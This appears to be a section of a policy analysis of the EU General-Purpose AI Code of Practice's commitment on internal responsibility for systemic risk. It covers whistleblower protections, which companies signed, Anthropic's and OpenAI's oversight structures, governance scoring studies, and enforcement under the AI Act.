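Signatories must promote a healthy risk culture, but the seven indicators are only examples. A company does not have to run an anonymous survey, and the Code sets no minimum score if it does. The indicators are still useful to a regulator. In the invented company, for instance, the AI Office could ask whether a safety vice-president who works for the Head of Research has "sufficient independence", which the conditions in Measure 8.1 do not fully cover.

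### Whistleblowers

Staff are often the first to know when a company ignores its own safety rules, and they may be the only people who can tell a board or regulator that managers have given it incomplete information. The chairs dealt with whistleblowers differently in each version of the Code.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of infringements of the Act. Measure 19 of the Code's first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, would have committed signatories to set up whistleblowing channels and provide appropriate protections. The only specific step it required was that signatories tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one was in operation. The chairs asked whether the Code should highlight other parts of the Directive.

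Various stakeholders wanted the chairs to restate the Directive's most important obligations, and in December they did. Commitment 18 of the second draft, also published by the European Commission, was for companies with more than 50 employees and summarised the Directive's main requirements:

- secure, confidential internal channels for written and oral reports;
- an impartial person or department that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months;
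- proper records that respect confidentiality and data protection;
- clear information on how to report inside and outside the company;
- protection from all forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and harassment.

The draft's potential KPIs went further than this list and included an anonymous channel specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk, yearly awareness work such as training, and records of how many reports the company received and how quickly it responded.

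Some stakeholders then objected that a summary in the Code could diverge from the Directive and create legal ambiguity, while several small companies and civil society organisations supported a reference to the Directive. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs proposed moving the summary to a recital and replacing it with a short commitment not to retaliate against any worker who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or national authorities. Companies would also remind workers every year of an AI Office mailbox, if one existed. The commitment, which the chairs called a "modest" requirement, had no size threshold because stakeholders had worried that the Directive did not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees.

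In the final text, whistleblower protection is no longer a separate commitment and appears only in the last two indicators of a healthy risk culture. The wording on retaliation is more detailed than before. It covers legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments as well as dismissal and demotion, and it protects anyone with reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. But because non-retaliation is listed only as an example, a signatory that fired an employee for writing to the AI Office would not automatically breach the Code, though it would find it very hard to argue that it promotes a healthy risk culture.

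Such a company could also break the law. A recital in the final Code confirms that Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under the Directive and the national laws that implement it. Companies covered by those laws must still have reporting channels, respond to reports on time and not retaliate, whether or not they have signed the Code.

The legal protection has gaps, however, because Article 87 concerns infringements of the AI Act. An engineer who reports that the company skipped a required model evaluation is probably covered, but one who reports that a lawful release is dangerous is less clearly covered. The third draft's commitment would have covered both if they reported a systemic risk.

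In their closing statement, the chairs of the safety chapter acknowledged "the limitations of current legal protections". They recommended that the AI Office create a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, which it later did. They thought people using the channel should be able to communicate anonymously and have the same rights as people who report to national authorities, including set response times, options for going public and clarity about disclosing trade secrets. The statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.

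### Reactions

The chairs called the safety chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but noted that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and faced legal constraints. CSET was also largely positive. It judged that the chapter went far beyond current industry practice, and it listed clear internal responsibilities and a healthy risk culture among the structures that support risk management.

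Its main criticism was about secrecy. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they don't have to publish them for models that are similarly safe to existing ones. This also limits public scrutiny of internal oversight. If a company relies on a council it calls independent, outsiders may be unable to find out who sits on it, so the AI Office may be the only body that can check whether it is independent.

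In July 2025, Meta said it would not sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support, according to CSET. Their support was for the Code as a whole and is not evidence that they liked Commitment 8 in particular, but the final wording met much of what providers had asked for in February. It does not prescribe reporting lines or require a corporate audit function, although it restores a check that providers had wanted to scrap, on whether companies follow their Frameworks. Supporters of mandatory internal audit got less of what they wanted, because the Code recognises audit as good practice but lets companies do without it.

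The wording may change. In their closing statement, the chairs asked the Commission to review and update the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with input from independent experts. The Commission could use a review to define what makes an oversight body independent.

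## What signatories do, August 2025 to December 2026

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore accepted Commitment 8, on responsibility for systemic risk, but has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

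xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company acknowledged that part of the Code promotes AI safety. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

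Meta refused to sign any part of the Code and cited legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Neither company's reported objections focus on the rules on boards or internal oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the Commission's list.

Commitment 8 does not necessarily affect every company that signed the Code. Many of the 21 signatories are smaller developers that may have no model with systemic risk, and the European Commission does not show which of them signed the safety chapter. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers with no such model, and no plans to develop one, can choose whether to sign that chapter.

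### Anthropic: a board, a trust and a responsible scaling officer

Anthropic has two documents on severe risks. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, and "other regulatory requirements", according to its Transparency Hub. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and covers what the company considers best practice. The policy describes in detail who decides what, but it is not written around the Code's four responsibilities, so comparing it with Measure 8.1 requires some interpretation.

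Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board of directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

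The board and the Trust therefore normally receive a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. But both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. The stricter rule is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will often find that argument attractive.

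The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, ensures that the policy has enough resources, interprets its wording and receives reports that the company has broken it. In the Code's terms, the role combines ownership of the risks with monitoring. This may not break the presumption's ban on combining monitoring with research or product development, because approving a release is not the same as developing a product, but the officer still monitors decisions they helped to make. The policy also leaves unclear whether this "designated member of staff" belongs to the management body, as the presumption requires.

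About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer does not judge whether the company's decisions about risk were right. Other external reviewers can examine the reasoning in a Risk Report, but Anthropic has to hire them only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

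The Trust gained that power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers and a right to regular briefings. Its main power, however, is over the board. The Trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its share offering. According to the same filing, a company controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it.

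The Trust has a good claim to be a "suitable independent body" under Measure 8.1, because its trustees are financially disinterested and it has real powers. But it acts mainly by choosing directors and does not approve most releases, and its powers may not be secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, executives could in some circumstances, with the staff's support, override a body that is supposed to help oversee them.

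### OpenAI: an Irish board and a nonprofit's committee

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit emerging laws, including California's (OpenAI, 2026). The document also serves as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires.

OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's models in the EU, and its board of directors exercises systemic risk oversight "for EU purposes". This formally fits Measure 8.1 well, because the provider's board holds the supervisory function of its management body. However, OpenAI does not explain in the framework who sits on this board, how often it discusses systemic risk, or whether it could stop a release that executives in the United States wanted. A subsidiary's directors may have little practical influence even though they have full legal responsibility.

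The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is a more powerful overseer. The foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's structure, says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Zico Kolter chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, who has evaluated advanced models for the US government, is joining it and will attend the for-profit company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

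The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns on OpenAI's governance. The nonprofit also appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. Kolter testified during the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had used its authority to delay releases. The coalition calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. The testimony is still more informative than a policy document because it describes something the overseers did.

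Under its new framework, OpenAI presents material framework updates to both the committee and the Irish board, but it does not explain how the two would settle a disagreement. The AI Office may need to look at both, because the Irish board formally oversees systemic risk in the EU, while the committee is the one known to have delayed a model.

The framework contains less about the other three responsibilities. OpenAI does not name an executive who owns systemic risk, and refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on whether risks are acceptable. Legal and compliance staff review whether the people managing risk are following the framework. OpenAI also assesses the framework at least once every 12 months and draws up a plan to fix any failure to follow it, but does not say who carries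 out the assessment or receives the results. It mentions no internal audit function, and says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

Some of these roles may already have changed. The framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose updates to it. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an OECD incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups. The Code does not forbid such a reorganisation, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to follow how responsibilities are allocated. If the framework needs a material update as a result, OpenAI's rules require it to publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

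### The two companies compared

The table sorts each company's published arrangements under the Code's four responsibilities. "Undisclosed" means the company does not give the information in its framework, though the role may still exist.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board of directors; the Trust receives briefings and must approve some Risk Reports | Board of OpenAI Ireland; Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation |
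| Type of overseer | Full board and a separate trust | Subsidiary's full board and a committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Ownership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible executive undisclosed |
| Support and monitoring | Responsible Scaling Officer | Legal and compliance staff, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Assurance | Internal reviews, a yearly third-party check of procedures and external review of some Risk Reports | Yearly assessment of the framework; assessor and any internal audit undisclosed |

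Both companies involve a board, although the Code would have let them rely on an independent council alone. The conditions listed in the third draft favoured assigning systemic risk to a committee of the board that directly runs the AI business. Neither company has publicly done so. OpenAI comes closest, with a committee of the nonprofit's board.

Other signatories had different arrangements in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares company frameworks with the Code, including Measures 8.1 to 8.3. For Google DeepMind, it cites internal councils. Their independence would depend on whether their members answer to the executives they review.

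The same comparison identifies no oversight body for xAI. It uses the framework xAI published on 20 August 2025, three weeks after the company announced it would sign the safety chapter. xAI may have named an overseer in the unredacted version for the AI Office, or changed its arrangements since.

### How companies score

The most detailed measurement of company practice is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scores the published frameworks of 12 developers, some of which have not signed the Code, against 65 weighted criteria, and gives a supporting quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, so a low score does not mean that a company has broken the Code.

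Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 20% on risk governance, which covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 75% on governance. That is 55 points above the median, the largest such gap in the study's four areas. They suggest that governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis because companies can copy practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks do not exist yet. Some AI developers have already committed to parts of stronger oversight, which weakens the argument that it is impractical for them.

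Two of the findings relate closely to Measure 8.1. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. It was also unclear in most frameworks who had the final decision or a veto over important steps such as pausing development.

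These results are useful, but they come from documents. The researchers caution that companies may not do what they write, that the scores reflect whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, and that scoring involves judgement. SaferAI staff also helped write the risk management proposal that supplied the benchmark, and other experts might weight the criteria differently.

A company's documents can understate or overstate its oversight. A company with a large internal audit department may not mention it in its safety framework, and would then score badly for something it does. Another may describe a risk officer at length and then ignore that person's advice. A reviewer who had only OpenAI's framework would not know that the Safety and Security Committee had delayed any releases. Minutes, budgets and staff interviews would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely have access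 to them.

The study, published in December 2025, also predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, so newer documents will not necessarily score higher.

### Whistleblower policies

Anthropic has published its rules for staff who want to report a breach of its safety policy. It posted an updated Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in March 2026, according to the safety policy's version history, which dates back to the first edition (Anthropic, 2023). The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

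Anthropic staff can report anonymously or under their own names, and can choose between several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic has committed to protecting staff who make reports from retaliation, and to updating the board every quarter on all reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. It promptly tells the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

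This reporting line partly offsets the officer's mixed duties, because directors can learn of a problem that the officer has overlooked or caused. It also goes further than the Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture, which do not mention regular reports to the board. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

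Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular security clearance could read its complete Risk Reports. Since July 2026, it has had to share the complete version with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that as it grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. That concern is reasonable, but the change reduces the number of people who could notice and report that an important fact is missing.

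OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists employees among several sources of information about safety incidents. It does not describe protection from retaliation, but companies often put such rules in separate employment policies, so a framework is a poor guide to whether a company protects whistleblowers. Staff who do not trust their employer's channels can use the AI Office's channel instead.

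### Enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request documents and information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, caps fines for these providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Signing the Code may reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of a company's commitments under a code of practice. Observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

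Article 55 does not require any particular oversight body, so to fine a company over a weak one, the Commission would probably have to link it to a failure the Act covers, such as an unreported serious incident. But Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. If the Commission asked a company who sat on its safety council and whom they reported to, a false answer could lead to a fine even if the council was lawful.

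Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This extra year matters less for Commitment 8 than for the rules on testing individual models, because a company has one set of directors and risk officers for all its models. A signatory that has released a newer model with systemic risk therefore already needs to have allocated the four responsibilities.
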